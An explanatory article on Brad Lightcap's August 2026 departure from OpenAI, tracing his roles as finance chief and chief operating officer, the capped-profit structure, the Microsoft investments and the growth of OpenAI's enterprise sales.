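# Brad Lightcap's departure from OpenAI in August 2026

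## What happened on August 11, 2026?

On Tuesday, August 11, 2026, Brad Lightcap announced that he was leaving OpenAI after about eight years to "start something new". He did not say what it was. He told staff in an internal memo and posted the message on X. Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, judged his exit the most significant of that year's many departures from OpenAI because of his long tenure and because he had set up so much of the company's basic structure.

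Lightcap ran OpenAI's finances from 2018 and its daily operations from 2022. In April 2026 he moved to a narrower job handling complex deals and investments, so he was no longer chief operating officer when the announcement came, although several outlets described him that way.

### OpenAI in 2018 and in 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a research organisation. Its founders included Sam Altman, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, an early employee of the payments company Stripe; and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning specialist from Google, according to The Information's company profile, *OpenAI*. Altman is now chief executive and Brockman is president. When Lightcap joined in 2018, OpenAI was still a nonprofit laboratory with 40 employees, no product and no clear way to earn money, according to 王 (2026), *突发：OpenAI“1号商务员工”离职，或将创业*, published by the Chinese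 technology outlet Zhidongxi.

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the price that investors put on the company climbed steeply afterwards. The Twenty Minute VC (2024), an investment podcast, gave OpenAI's valuation as $90 billion in April 2024, with revenue above $2 billion. By December 2025 Fortune (2025) was calling it a $500 billion startup. The day before Lightcap's announcement, OpenAI closed a $7 billion tender offer at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *Brad Lightcap is leaving OpenAI after eight years to start something new*. A tender offer is an organised purchase of shares from employees and other holders. It lets them turn their shares into cash while the company is still private and nobody can sell the stock on an exchange. (The Next Web also wrote that the valuation had quadrupled in roughly four months. The December figure makes that very unlikely.)

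OpenAI was also preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a public stock market. 王 reported that it had filed confidentially in June and had not set a date. A confidential filing lets the regulator begin its review before the public sees the company's accounts. Fortune's *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures* (2026), published three days after Lightcap's announcement, said the listing was expected in 2027. Forlini wrote that the offering could value OpenAI at more than $1 trillion.

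OpenAI sells ChatGPT to individuals, who subscribe to it, and to organisations, which buy it for their staff. Software developers also pay to use OpenAI's models in their own products through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. The industry calls sales to organisations the enterprise business.

In April 2026, OpenAI said it had nearly one billion users, in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Operations Chief Changes Jobs Amid IPO Preparations*. Its position among business customers looked less secure. On the evening of August 11, Semafor's *More OpenAI executives exit* (2026) described a company fighting the perception that it had lost ground to Anthropic, which observers thought was ahead in valuation and enterprise adoption. Lightcap had spent much of his time at OpenAI on enterprise sales.

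### The farewell letter

Lightcap shared his message with OpenAI's staff before posting it on X. 东方财富网's *OpenAI高管Brad Lightcap将离职开启“新项目”* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese financial site, reported the internal memo at 12:59 p.m. New York time. An hour later, Forlini quoted the X post and noted that Lightcap had sent the text to the OpenAI team earlier in the day.

Lightcap called the news "bittersweet". He recalled how Altman, whom he knew from Y Combinator, had introduced him to Brockman and Sutskever. As Open Magazine's *Meet Brad Lightcap* retold the passage, the pitch he heard was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match or surpass people at most tasks, could become achievable because models would improve at a predictable rate as researchers made them larger. "The mission" in Lightcap's letter refers to OpenAI's declared mission of making sure that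 AGI benefits all of humanity. He wrote that he would not have believed anyone who told him in 2018 where the company would be eight years later.

He then wrote that he had had the privilege of building "the first versions of most of our operations and ...", "from Finance to Legal, People, CorpSec, GTM/Gov, Partnerships, and more". "People" is the human resources department and "CorpSec" is corporate security. "GTM" stands for go-to-market, the staff who find, sign and support customers. At OpenAI this group included sales representatives as well as employees who worked on customer success (helping existing customers use what they had bought), developer relations and strategic partnerships, according to 王. Open Magazine took "Gov" to mean government relations, but since Lightcap paired it with go-to-market, the department might also have sold to governments.

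Lightcap took credit only for the first versions of most of these teams, which leaves room for the people who ran them later. He also wrote that the most rewarding part had been watching the teams mature under strong leaders, according to a summary in 中财网's *OpenAI长期COO Lightcap离职 将开启AI新事业* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. This is his own account of his work, written in a farewell letter on the day he resigned, so it is unlikely to include what went badly.

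Other lines in the letter are about OpenAI as a whole. Lightcap wrote that "we" had grown from a small research lab into "one of the most consequential companies of our time", and he mentioned the company's billionth user. That figure alone doesn't measure Lightcap's contribution, since researchers and engineers built the models that drew those users. His narrower sentence about the teams is more useful for judging what he contributed, because other people can confirm or dispute who set up a legal or finance department.

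The letter's comments about the future attracted the most curiosity. "Sitting here today, mission success feels within sight," Lightcap wrote. He said that over the previous few months he had been "focused on the next horizon" and on what would stand in the way of that success. He believed there were "a few important new things the world will need to get right" in the period ahead and promised to share more soon.

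He named none of these things. Forlini suggested politics, infrastructure or public adoption of AI, but only as guesses. In the passages that reporters quoted, Lightcap also did not say he was founding a company, although many of them concluded that he was. The Chinese portal Sina (新浪网) reported in the headline of *OpenAI高管莱特卡普宣布离职创业，奥尔特曼感谢其贡献* (2026) that he was leaving to start a business. 王 wrote more cautiously that the phrase "start something new" might hint at one. A new company is the natural reading, but "something" could also mean a fund, an institute or a campaign.

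Lightcap said he was "not going far", believed in OpenAI "more than ever", and wanted to help his colleagues "advance the mission from a different vantage point". He said he would stay for a few more weeks to help with the transition. He closed with an old joke among OpenAI's staff, that "the real AGI is the friends you made" along the way.

### Altman's reply

Altman replied to the post on X the same day. NDTV's *OpenAI Faces Another Exit* reported that he called Lightcap one of the few people who had understood the idea when OpenAI still sounded "totally crazy", and said the company would not be where it is without him. According to 王, who quoted the reply in Chinese, Altman began by thanking Lightcap for everything he had done and ended by saying he looked forward to working together on what comes next. Neither man explained what they might work on. The remark could be a courtesy, or it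 could mean that OpenAI expects to deal with whatever Lightcap sets up.

Some early coverage contains the opposite claim, that Altman kept silent. Forlini wrote that neither Altman nor Brockman had commented publicly at the time of writing. The Next Web reported that no major outlet had carried a statement from Altman, and called this unusual for a chief executive who typically posts warmly about departing colleagues.

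The publication times settle the matter. Forlini's article carries the time 1:56 p.m. in New York. 新浪网 published its report at 7:35 the next morning in Beijing, which is twelve hours ahead of New York in August, and that report already included Altman's comment under the post. He therefore replied by 7:35 p.m. New York time on August 11, and probably during the afternoon. The Next Web either went to press before the reply or missed it. A gap of a few hours is no evidence of a quarrel between the two men. (The time difference also explains why Chinese outlets date the announcement to August 12.)

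### Lightcap's career and posts

Lightcap holds degrees in economics and history from Duke University, according to Milken Institute's *Brad Lightcap*, a speaker biography from his time as chief operating officer. He led finance and operations projects at Dropbox, the file-storage company, and NDTV also lists the bank JPMorgan among his former employers. He went from Dropbox to Y Combinator Continuity, Y Combinator's arm for investing in startups that had begun to grow. *The Invisible Architect of OpenAI's Commercial Empire* (2025), a personal blog post, dates that move to January 2016, after nearly three years at Dropbox. The Milken biography confirms both employers, but the dates come only from the blog.

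Altman was president of Y Combinator at the time, and the two worked together there before Lightcap followed him to OpenAI in 2018. Lightcap started as chief financial officer and became chief operating officer (COO) in 2022. As COO he oversaw business, operations and strategic partnerships, and managed the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies.

Denise Dresser, a former chief executive of the workplace messaging company Slack, was OpenAI's chief revenue officer (CRO), the executive responsible for sales. When Lightcap gave up the COO post in April, Dresser took on most of his responsibilities and remained CRO, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). On August 14, Fortune reported that she was leaving too, and that Dali Rajic, previously president and COO of the security company Wiz, would replace her.

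Much of the August coverage was unclear about this change of post. NDTV opened its report by saying that OpenAI "has lost its chief operating officer", and 中财网 also called Lightcap the COO in its first sentence, though it mentioned his later move to special projects further down. The title was four months out of date. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) had reported on April 3, from an internal memo, that he would now lead special projects and report directly to Altman. Ticong (2026), in *Top OpenAI Executive Brad Lightcap Departs After Nearly Eight Years*, correctly called him the former COO. The difference matters because a company that loses its sitting COO shortly before an IPO has to find someone to run its daily business, and OpenAI had already handed that work to other executives in the spring.

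| Dates | Organisation | Post or qualification | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dates given | Duke University | Degrees in economics and history | Milken Institute |
| No dates given | JPMorgan | Post not stated | NDTV |
| About 2013 to January 2016 | Dropbox | Finance and operations | Milken Institute; dates from *The Invisible Architect of OpenAI's Commercial Empire* |
| January 2016 to 2018 | Y Combinator Continuity | Investor | The Twenty Minute VC; starting date from *The Invisible Architect of OpenAI's Commercial Empire* |
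| 2018 to 2022 | OpenAI | Chief financial officer | Forlini |
| 2022 to April 2026 | OpenAI | Chief operating officer | Forlini |
| From April 2026 | OpenAI | Head of special projects, reporting to Altman | Bloomberg |
| August 11, 2026 | OpenAI | Announces his departure, to follow after a few weeks | Forlini |

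## What did Lightcap build as OpenAI's first finance chief?

Lightcap became chief financial officer after about 25 people had turned the job down. He told the story in April 2024 in 20VC's *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, a podcast interview. As an investor at Y Combinator, he had followed startups working on difficult technology such as fusion reactors, quantum computers and satellites. OpenAI stood out to him because its systems kept getting better, which made it less of an all-or-nothing bet, and he began spending time with Brockman and Sutskever.

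Altman needed a finance chief, and Lightcap tried to help him recruit one. Nobody Lightcap asked wanted to join what he called a "sleepy nonprofit" (Nusca, 2025, *What an expanded mandate means for OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap*). Lightcap told 20VC he was so embarrassed to report this to Altman that he offered to help on "nights and weekends". That soon became a full-time job. Altman was still splitting his time between OpenAI and Y Combinator, and recalled going full-time at OpenAI only by the spring or summer of 2019.

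王 gave nearly the same account in August 2026, except that in it Lightcap interviewed more than 20 candidates. Lightcap himself said only that he had asked people whether they would want the post, and some of them may have said no before any interview. The number is also rough, since he was recalling it six years later and said "probably", but Altman was sitting beside him and did not correct him.

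### More computing power than donations could buy

Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's finances in this period comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, another of its founders, sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, alleging that they had broken a commitment to keep the company a nonprofit. A jury ruled against Musk in May 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. It found that he had sued too late, so neither judge nor jury decided whether his allegations were true, according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. Musk said he would appeal.

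When OpenAI launched in 2015, it announced that its donors had committed $1 billion, but it received far less. In an October 2025 motion in the Musk case, OpenAI (2025) said it had received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020. Musk had pushed for the billion-dollar figure, arguing in an email that $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside the spending of Google and Facebook, and had offered to cover whatever others didn't give. Fortune (2024) quoted the email and reported that, according to OpenAI, less than $45 million came from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

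Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers put Musk's share at about $38 million in a January 2026 ruling (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, then stopped, but kept paying for OpenAI's office space until September 2020. He left the board in February 2018. So Lightcap took over the finances of a laboratory that had just lost regular income from one of its largest donors.

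OpenAI's costs were about to rise steeply. It had found that its most impressive results came from the systems that used the most computing power, which required large numbers of specialised chips, and it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. In December 2018 Musk told his former colleagues to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to a timeline that OpenAI published. Donors were unlikely to provide that much, because people who give to a nonprofit "never get to see any of it back". An OpenAI speaker said this in a Stanford talk published by STVP (2024), the university's entrepreneurship programme.

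### The capped-profit company

OpenAI's solution was to let investors make a profit, but only up to a limit. On March 11, 2019, it announced a "capped-profit" company called OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). The company was a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners share in the profits. The original nonprofit became the general partner, and investors and employees became limited partners.

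The nonprofit then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company, according to the judge's order on FindLaw. From then on, the company did the work and the nonprofit's board supervised it.

OpenAI described several rules meant to keep investors from taking control. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the partnership. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

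The company agreed in advance with each limited partner on a ceiling for returns. For investors in the first round, who included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the ceiling was 100 times their investment. Any returns above that went to the nonprofit.

TechCrunch illustrated the rule with a $10 million investment. The ceiling is 100 × $10 million, or $1 billion. The table shows four possible outcomes for that stake. For simplicity, it leaves out other investors and the order of payment.

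| Return earned on the $10 million stake | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 (and loses the $10 million) | $0 |
| $200 million | $200 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

The nonprofit gets nothing from this stake until the investor has made a hundredfold return, which very few investments do. According to the order on FindLaw, an OpenAI representative testified that the cap for the whole partnership was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would receive the remaining profits only after investors and staff had reached it. Altman described the arrangement more modestly to Musk in March 2019, writing that investors understood "they should never expect a profit". Both descriptions can be true, since OpenAI LP might have earned nothing, but the cap would have limited investors only if OpenAI had become one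 of the most profitable companies in history.

It is unclear how much of this design was Lightcap's work. The founders were already debating a for-profit affiliate in 2017. Altman was working on a new fundraising structure in January 2018 and sent Musk a draft of the terms on August 31. Accounts of Lightcap's career give only the year he joined, so he could have arrived before or after that draft. Brockman and Sutskever signed the public announcement. Lightcap's name does not appear in the judge's summary of these events or in the unredacted parts of the summary in OpenAI's motion.

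A finance chief would normally help write such terms and negotiate them with investors, so Lightcap probably helped with the structure, though that is a guess based on his title. Altman also joked to 20VC that he himself was "financially illiterate", which suggests that he relied on Lightcap for this sort of work. The basic idea seems to have come from the founders.

### Microsoft's first billion

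In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI LP. Fortune (2019) reported that the investment was not part of the first round, so the hundredfold ceiling did not apply. Microsoft could receive profits of up to $20 billion, or 20 times its investment, according to the order on FindLaw.

According to the same order, Microsoft had to build a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models and would be OpenAI's only cloud computing supplier. In exchange, Microsoft got an exclusive licence to commercialise one OpenAI model for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source. Brockman told Fortune at the time that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, but the contract seems to have obliged it to license at least one model.

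Musk's lawyers later gave a more critical account, which *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) summarised from the unsealed evidence. According to their filing, Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion and then halved it, hoping a smaller investment would "press OpenAI to commercialize". Microsoft's finance chief wrote in an internal email that the cap on its profits was not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". At Microsoft's request, OpenAI left the 20-fold return out of its public announcement. The lawyers were trying to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so their choice of evidence is one-sided, but the judge's order confirms the $20 billion limit.

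The negotiators who appear in the court record are Altman and, at Microsoft, chief executive Satya Nadella and technology chief Kevin Scott. Altman also credited Hoffman, calling him "instrumental to getting the first MSFT deal done" in an October 2022 text exchange. Lightcap comes up in Heath's highlights only in text messages from November 2023, when the board had fired Altman and Microsoft was discussing hiring most of OpenAI's staff. Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. He evidently knew in detail who owned what, as a former finance chief would, but the messages don't show what part he played in the 2019 deal.

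### How the cap ended

Later investors negotiated their own profit caps. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", according to a forum post titled *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*. Microsoft's next two investments fit that remark. It invested another $2 billion in March 2021 with a cap of $12 billion, six times its money. In January 2023 it agreed to invest $10 billion more, with a cap that started at $60 billion and would rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025, according to the order on FindLaw. If that increase compounded, the cap would double in about four years.

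OpenAI then dropped the caps. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control and that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, which has to consider its mission as well as its shareholders, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI announced the finished structure on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, now holds ordinary shares, and all stockholders gain proportionally when the company's value rises.

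Under the new rules, an investor like the one in the table can keep all of the gains. The Foundation no longer has to wait for investors to reach their caps, because its stake of about 26 percent gains value whenever the company does. It gave up its claim to everything above the caps, which would have been worth more than the stake only if OpenAI's profits had become enormous.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

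OpenAI's partners also supplied money for investing in other companies. The OpenAI Startup Fund began at the end of 2021 with $175 million, and its gross assets had passed $325 million by the spring of 2024, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. It bought stakes in companies such as the language-learning app Speak, the coding tool Cursor and Harvey, which makes tools for lawyers. Microsoft was among the backers, but OpenAI put in no money, according to Inquirer's *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*.

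At first Altman legally owned the fund and was its general partner. OpenAI marketed it as something like a corporate venture arm, which normally belongs to the company and invests the company's money. But Altman had raised this fund's money from outside investors and made the investment decisions himself, as NDTV explained.

Helen Toner, a member of the board that fired Altman in 2023, testified in the Musk case that the directors hadn't known he owned the fund. They found out after another director, Adam D'Angelo, heard questions about it at a dinner and emailed colleagues to ask how it worked. Toner was concerned because Altman was supposed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI, according to testimony quoted by Heath. She also said he had a financial stake in the fund. OpenAI agrees that he owned the fund but denies that he had a stake in it. In a statement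 to Axios, quoted by Quartz, the company said the arrangement was temporary and "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam".

A regulatory filing dated March 29, 2024 showed that control of the fund had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner there since 2021. Hathaway had already led its investments in Harvey and Speak, according to Quartz.

Even so, Lightcap was still described as the fund's manager. In October 2025, Garfinkle (2025) wrote in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap on what history teaches us about AI* that he "also leads" it, and the notes to Uncapped's *Brad Lightcap from OpenAI* (2026), a podcast episode dated April 1, 2026, credit him with managing it. Most likely, Hathaway had legal control and handled the investments, while Lightcap oversaw the fund as an OpenAI executive. Both descriptions of Lightcap are single lines in interview introductions that don't specify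 when he took charge or which investments he chose. News of his move to special projects came two days after the podcast. That job included investments, so he may well have remained in charge of the fund until August.

By October 2025 the fund had also become more complicated. The defendants listed in OpenAI's motion include the original fund and four special-purpose vehicles, each with its own general partner. Investors typically use such vehicles to pool money for a single deal.

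### The first paid product

When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, it wrote that it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". Its roughly 100 employees worked mainly on AI capabilities, safety and policy.

That changed in 2020, when OpenAI started charging developers to use its models through its API. Developers no longer needed to train a model or own the chips to run it. That September, Musk publicly complained about a report that Microsoft had exclusively licensed GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. He wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open", according to the order on FindLaw.

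Microsoft's influence on the business grew in 2021. A new agreement that March let it commercialise any model short of AGI that OpenAI developed during the contract, with the two companies sharing the revenue. Three months later Microsoft released GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant and its first product based on OpenAI's technology. Musk's lawyers also alleged that Microsoft required OpenAI to bring in $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion. OpenAI responded by enlarging the team that brought its products to market, according to the filing quoted by Heath.

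Lightcap's role in the early API business is unclear. 王 called him OpenAI's first business employee, and Lightcap took credit in his farewell letter for the first version of the go-to-market team. Altman's account in the 20VC interview suggests that Lightcap started in sales later. Altman said that Lightcap had "joined to do finance" and that OpenAI had had no significant business until very recently. When it became clear that the business would grow very fast, Altman looked around the room for someone to build it and asked Lightcap, who replied, "okay, I'll figure it out."

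Altman did not date that conversation. Lightcap became chief operating officer in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. In the same interview he said that OpenAI had done very well with developers because it tended to "build for who we know", and that large organisations were still "a new focus".

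## How did OpenAI learn to sell its models to companies?

When Lightcap became chief operating officer in 2022, OpenAI largely thought of itself as a company that made tools for developers and businesses. Weeks before ChatGPT came out that November, the company's executives spent a whole meeting debating whether to release the chatbot. Chips were scarce, and people "were not 100% sure" it was worth their time, Lightcap later told CNBC in an interview that OODA Loop quoted. Altman favoured "just trying it".

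Months before ChatGPT's success, OpenAI staff showed several larger companies GPT-4, which it had not yet released, and asked them to pay to use it in their own software, those companies told The Information. After ChatGPT, companies started coming to OpenAI. Lightcap told CNBC that customers poured in "from all directions" in 2023, a remark that 王 quoted in Chinese.

### Seats, tokens and custom deployments

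OpenAI's simplest product for organisations is a seat, which is one employee's account on a business version of ChatGPT, sold at a fixed price. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, in August 2023 after a trial with 20 companies, including the payments company Block and the design company Canva, according to The Decoder. In January 2024, it added a plan for smaller businesses, with teams of as few as two people.

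Selling seats takes a lot of persuasion. OpenAI hired Maggie Hott in early 2023 to build its ChatGPT Enterprise sales team. The buyers are finance chiefs, heads of human resources and managers of business units, she says in *How We Built ChatGPT Enterprise’s Sales Team from Absolute Zero*. Her buyers wanted to hear about productivity, legal compliance and how their staff would adapt. Customers pay for seats even if nobody uses them, so the seller also has to get employees to use the product before the contract comes up for renewal.

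Customers of the API pay for tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so their bill rises and falls with use. The buyer is usually a chief technology officer or a developer, and many sign up without speaking to a salesperson. Larger accounts need technical help with connecting the model to their software and with rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given time. The job site Indeed, for example, uses the API in a feature that invites people to apply for jobs. The feature increased applications by 20 percent, according to OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (2025). By April 2026, the API was handling more than 15 billion tokens a minute (Dresser, *The next phase of enterprise AI*, 2026).

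Some jobs need more than a chatbot or an API key. An insurer might want to process claims with an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps using other software. The insurer has to give the agent access to customer records, decide what it may change and test it on real cases. Somebody has to study how the insurer works and set this up, so the insurer pays for that work as well as for the model. OpenAI offers a platform called Frontier for building and managing agents, and Dresser named Oracle, State Farm and Uber among its customers. Consulting firms do some of the installation. In May 2026 OpenAI also launched a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, to put its own engineers inside customers' organisations.

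### From the first call to wide use

Hott's account makes it possible to follow a typical sale of ChatGPT Enterprise. Suppose the customer is an insurance company with 5,000 employees.

A junior salesperson, who finds prospects and books meetings, contacts a director at a company. OpenAI's team tried to reach several people at each company and reached an average of 2.3. It then decided whether the company was worth pursuing by looking for at least 1,000 employees (later 500), a specific goal, a contact with access to the budget and a willingness to run a trial.

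A more senior salesperson then takes over the insurer's case. Hott's first three hires at this level specialised in finance, technology and healthcare, because she thought buyers would expect OpenAI to know their regulations. On the first long call, the salesperson asks what the insurer wants to use ChatGPT for and who will make the decision. OpenAI then demonstrates ChatGPT doing the kind of work the insurer does, such as summarising claims. After that, the insurer's security staff examine how OpenAI handles data.

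If they are satisfied, a group of employees tries the product for 30 to 60 days. The two companies agree beforehand on how to judge success, perhaps by the time it takes to summarise a claim. OpenAI's team uses the results to estimate what the insurer would gain from a wider rollout, presents the estimate to the insurer's executives and negotiates a contract. The whole process took four to six months on average. Afterwards, a customer success manager helps more departments start using the product.

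Hott wrote that her team won more than 60 percent of its deals and that over 95 percent of enterprise customers expanded their use within a year. She was reporting on her own team and defined neither figure, so a customer that went from 1,000 seats to 1,010 might count as expanding. OpenAI also had an unusual advantage in the early days. Lightcap told CNBC in December 2023 that "many, many, many thousands" of companies were on the waiting list.

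### Where pilots stall

A trial can please everyone who took part and still change little about the company. An employee may write reports faster with ChatGPT while the approvals and old databases involved stay the same.

Although he was in charge of sales, Lightcap repeatedly said that AI had not yet transformed companies. In December 2023 he told CNBC that the idea that AI could deliver "substantive business change" in "one fell swoop" was overhyped, according to The Verge's *OpenAI COO thinks AI for business is overhyped* (2023). In October 2025 he told Garfinkle that large companies were "gigantic, complex organisms" and that models that could affect a whole company did not exist yet. Models were only starting to use tools and correct their own mistakes. In February 2026 he said that AI had still not really entered companies' business processes, according to PoweredbyAI's *OpenAI COO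 says ‘we have not yet really seen AI penetrate enterprise’*.

Part of the trouble is technical, because a chatbot with no access to the insurer's claims system can only work with what an employee pastes into it. Dresser wrote that companies were tired of separate AI tools "that don't talk to each other". Getting people to change their habits also takes time, and Hott said in hindsight she would have hired experts in this sooner.

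Customers also struggle to show that the money was well spent. On August 11, 2026, the day Lightcap announced his departure, OpenAI published a study of how companies used ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, pointed out a small table showing no significant link between a company's revenue per employee and how much its employees used ChatGPT. The revenue figures date from before the companies adopted ChatGPT, so the study leaves open whether it pays off. The study also found that the most senior employees sent the fewest messages per user, so the people who approve the spending may know the product least.

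In November 2025, OpenAI cited a study from the Wharton business school in which 75 percent of companies reported a positive return and fewer than 5 percent a negative one. These returns are self-reported, which makes them weaker evidence than a comparison of similar companies with and without the product. OpenAI also said that pilots were getting shorter because so many employees already used ChatGPT at home.

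According to TBPN Digest's *Brad Lightcap on GPT-5's cross-industry impact, productivity gains* (2025), Lightcap argued in August 2025 that traditional systems integrators, the firms that large companies hire to connect their software, could not scale up AI projects effectively. He said newer firms specialising in AI would take over. OpenAI still worked with the older firms. Hott listed Deloitte, Accenture, IBM and PwC as early partners, and in April 2026 Dresser named Accenture, Capgemini, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group as partners for Frontier.

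### How the sales team grew

When Hott arrived at OpenAI in early 2023, fewer than ten people worked in sales and related jobs. Six account directors and one technical specialist were selling the API, and the company had no working installation of Salesforce, the standard software for tracking customers. She built a separate team for ChatGPT Enterprise because its buyers had little in common with API buyers.

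By early 2024 the go-to-market team had 150 members. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI sales leader says we see ourselves as AGI sherpas*, Aliisa Rosenthal, who led the team and reported to Lightcap, called them "AGI sherpas" who would guide customers through the arrival of AGI. They had no quotas and earned no commission, which is rare in software sales. OpenAI had a long waiting list, so it had less need to push its salespeople to find buyers.

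The best-known figure for the team's growth, from about 50 people to more than 700, comes from a 2025 CNBC profile of Lightcap. 王 repeated it when Lightcap resigned and dated the higher number to mid-2025. AllMind AI's *The man behind OpenAI's global expansion*, a summary of the profile, adds that the growth took 18 months. That would put the team at 50 around the beginning of 2024, when Rosenthal already had 150. CNBC's starting figure may be from a few months earlier, or it may cover fewer kinds of jobs. The team grew very fast on either count, but probably not fourteenfold in 18 months.

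OpenAI later merged the API and ChatGPT sales teams because many customers wanted both products and had to deal with both teams. Hott wrote that the merger affected 500 people, most of whom had been at OpenAI for less than six months. Everyone got a new role and a new manager and had to learn the other team's product. She dated the decision to early 2024 but also placed it 19 to 24 months after the work began, which would be late 2024 at the earliest. The later date fits Rosenthal's figure of 150 much better.

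The growth continued after Lightcap gave up the COO post. Dresser oversaw a commercial organisation of roughly 1,200 people, according to *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer?* (Forlini, 2026). Its current and former employees told Forlini that the constant changes of the past few years had been exhausting.

Lightcap was the executive responsible for this expansion until 2026, but Rosenthal ran the team from day to day, and Hott hired the first people to sell ChatGPT Enterprise. Their accounts fit the credit Lightcap took in his farewell letter if that credit is for setting up the department and choosing or supervising its leaders.

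### The partnerships he handled

In March 2025 Altman put Lightcap in charge of "business strategy, key partnerships, infrastructure, and operational excellence", Reuters reported. Lightcap was already speaking for OpenAI about partnerships in January 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has brought 260 companies onto ChatGPT Enterprise*, he discussed its talks with CNN, Fox and Time about paying to license their journalism, and said that 99 percent of its interactions with publishers had been positive. That was generous, since The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement only weeks earlier.

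In June 2025 the toymaker Mattel agreed to give its staff ChatGPT Enterprise and to develop AI products with OpenAI for brands such as Barbie and Hot Wheels. Business Chief's *How Is OpenAI’s CEO Leading Enterprise With New Alliances?* quoted Lightcap welcoming the agreement. The deal fell within his remit, though the quotation doesn't prove that he negotiated the terms.

Microsoft was OpenAI's most complicated partner because it was the company's lead investor but also competed with Lightcap's team for the same customers. According to AllMind AI, Microsoft formally listed OpenAI as a competitor and was developing its own models, while OpenAI kept about 80 percent of the revenue from its direct sales. The two companies later renegotiated. Microsoft may resell OpenAI's models until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are capped and end in 2030, according to Sacra, a research firm that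 covers private companies.

Lightcap also oversaw expansion abroad. OpenAI planned offices in Brazil, Australia and India in 2025. In the February 2026 interview he said India ranked fourth in Asia by enterprise seats, which is low for such a populous country. He also said OpenAI would open offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru.

### Customers, seats and revenue

Lightcap supplied most of the early customer figures. In January 2024 he said that 260 companies were paying for ChatGPT Enterprise and had more than 150,000 users between them, an average of about 580 per company. OpenAI sold this version only to large organisations, so many customers had probably given it to only some of their staff. A few months later he told Bloomberg that it had more than 600,000 users, as South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT Enterprise quadruples user numbers in first quarter* reported.

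In an August 2025 interview, Lightcap put the number of business seats at 5 million. TBPN Digest attributed them all to ChatGPT Enterprise, but they almost certainly included plans for smaller businesses. In November, OpenAI announced that it had 7 million seats across all its business plans, 40 percent more than two months earlier, which implies a total of about 5 million in September. Seat counts are also an uncertain guide to revenue because prices varied. In the same interview, Lightcap discussed an offer of ChatGPT to US government agencies for $1 a year.

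In November 2025 OpenAI also said it had more than 1 million business customers. Every organisation that paid for business use of ChatGPT or the API counted as one customer, whatever its size. OpenAI (2026) put the number at more than 2 million when it announced Rajic's appointment the following August.

At a shareholder meeting on August 14, 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said revenue was running at $40 billion a year, about double the figure a year earlier, and that more than half of it now came from businesses. An attendee gave the figures to The Next Web, which published them in *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. At the start of 2026, 60% of revenue had come from consumers and 40% from businesses. OpenAI had not expected the two to be equal until the end of the year.

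| Date | Figure | Who gave it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 260 companies and more than 150,000 users on ChatGPT Enterprise | Lightcap | The Decoder |
| Spring 2024 | More than 600,000 users on ChatGPT Enterprise | Lightcap | South China Morning Post |
| August 2025 | 5 million seats | Lightcap | TBPN Digest |
| November 2025 | More than 1 million business customers and 7 million seats | OpenAI | OpenAI |
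| Start of 2026 | Enterprise at 40% of revenue | Friar | The Next Web |
| April 2026 | Enterprise above 40% of revenue | Dresser | Dresser |
| August 2026 | More than 2 million business customers | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | $40 billion annualised revenue, more than half from enterprise | Friar | The Next Web |

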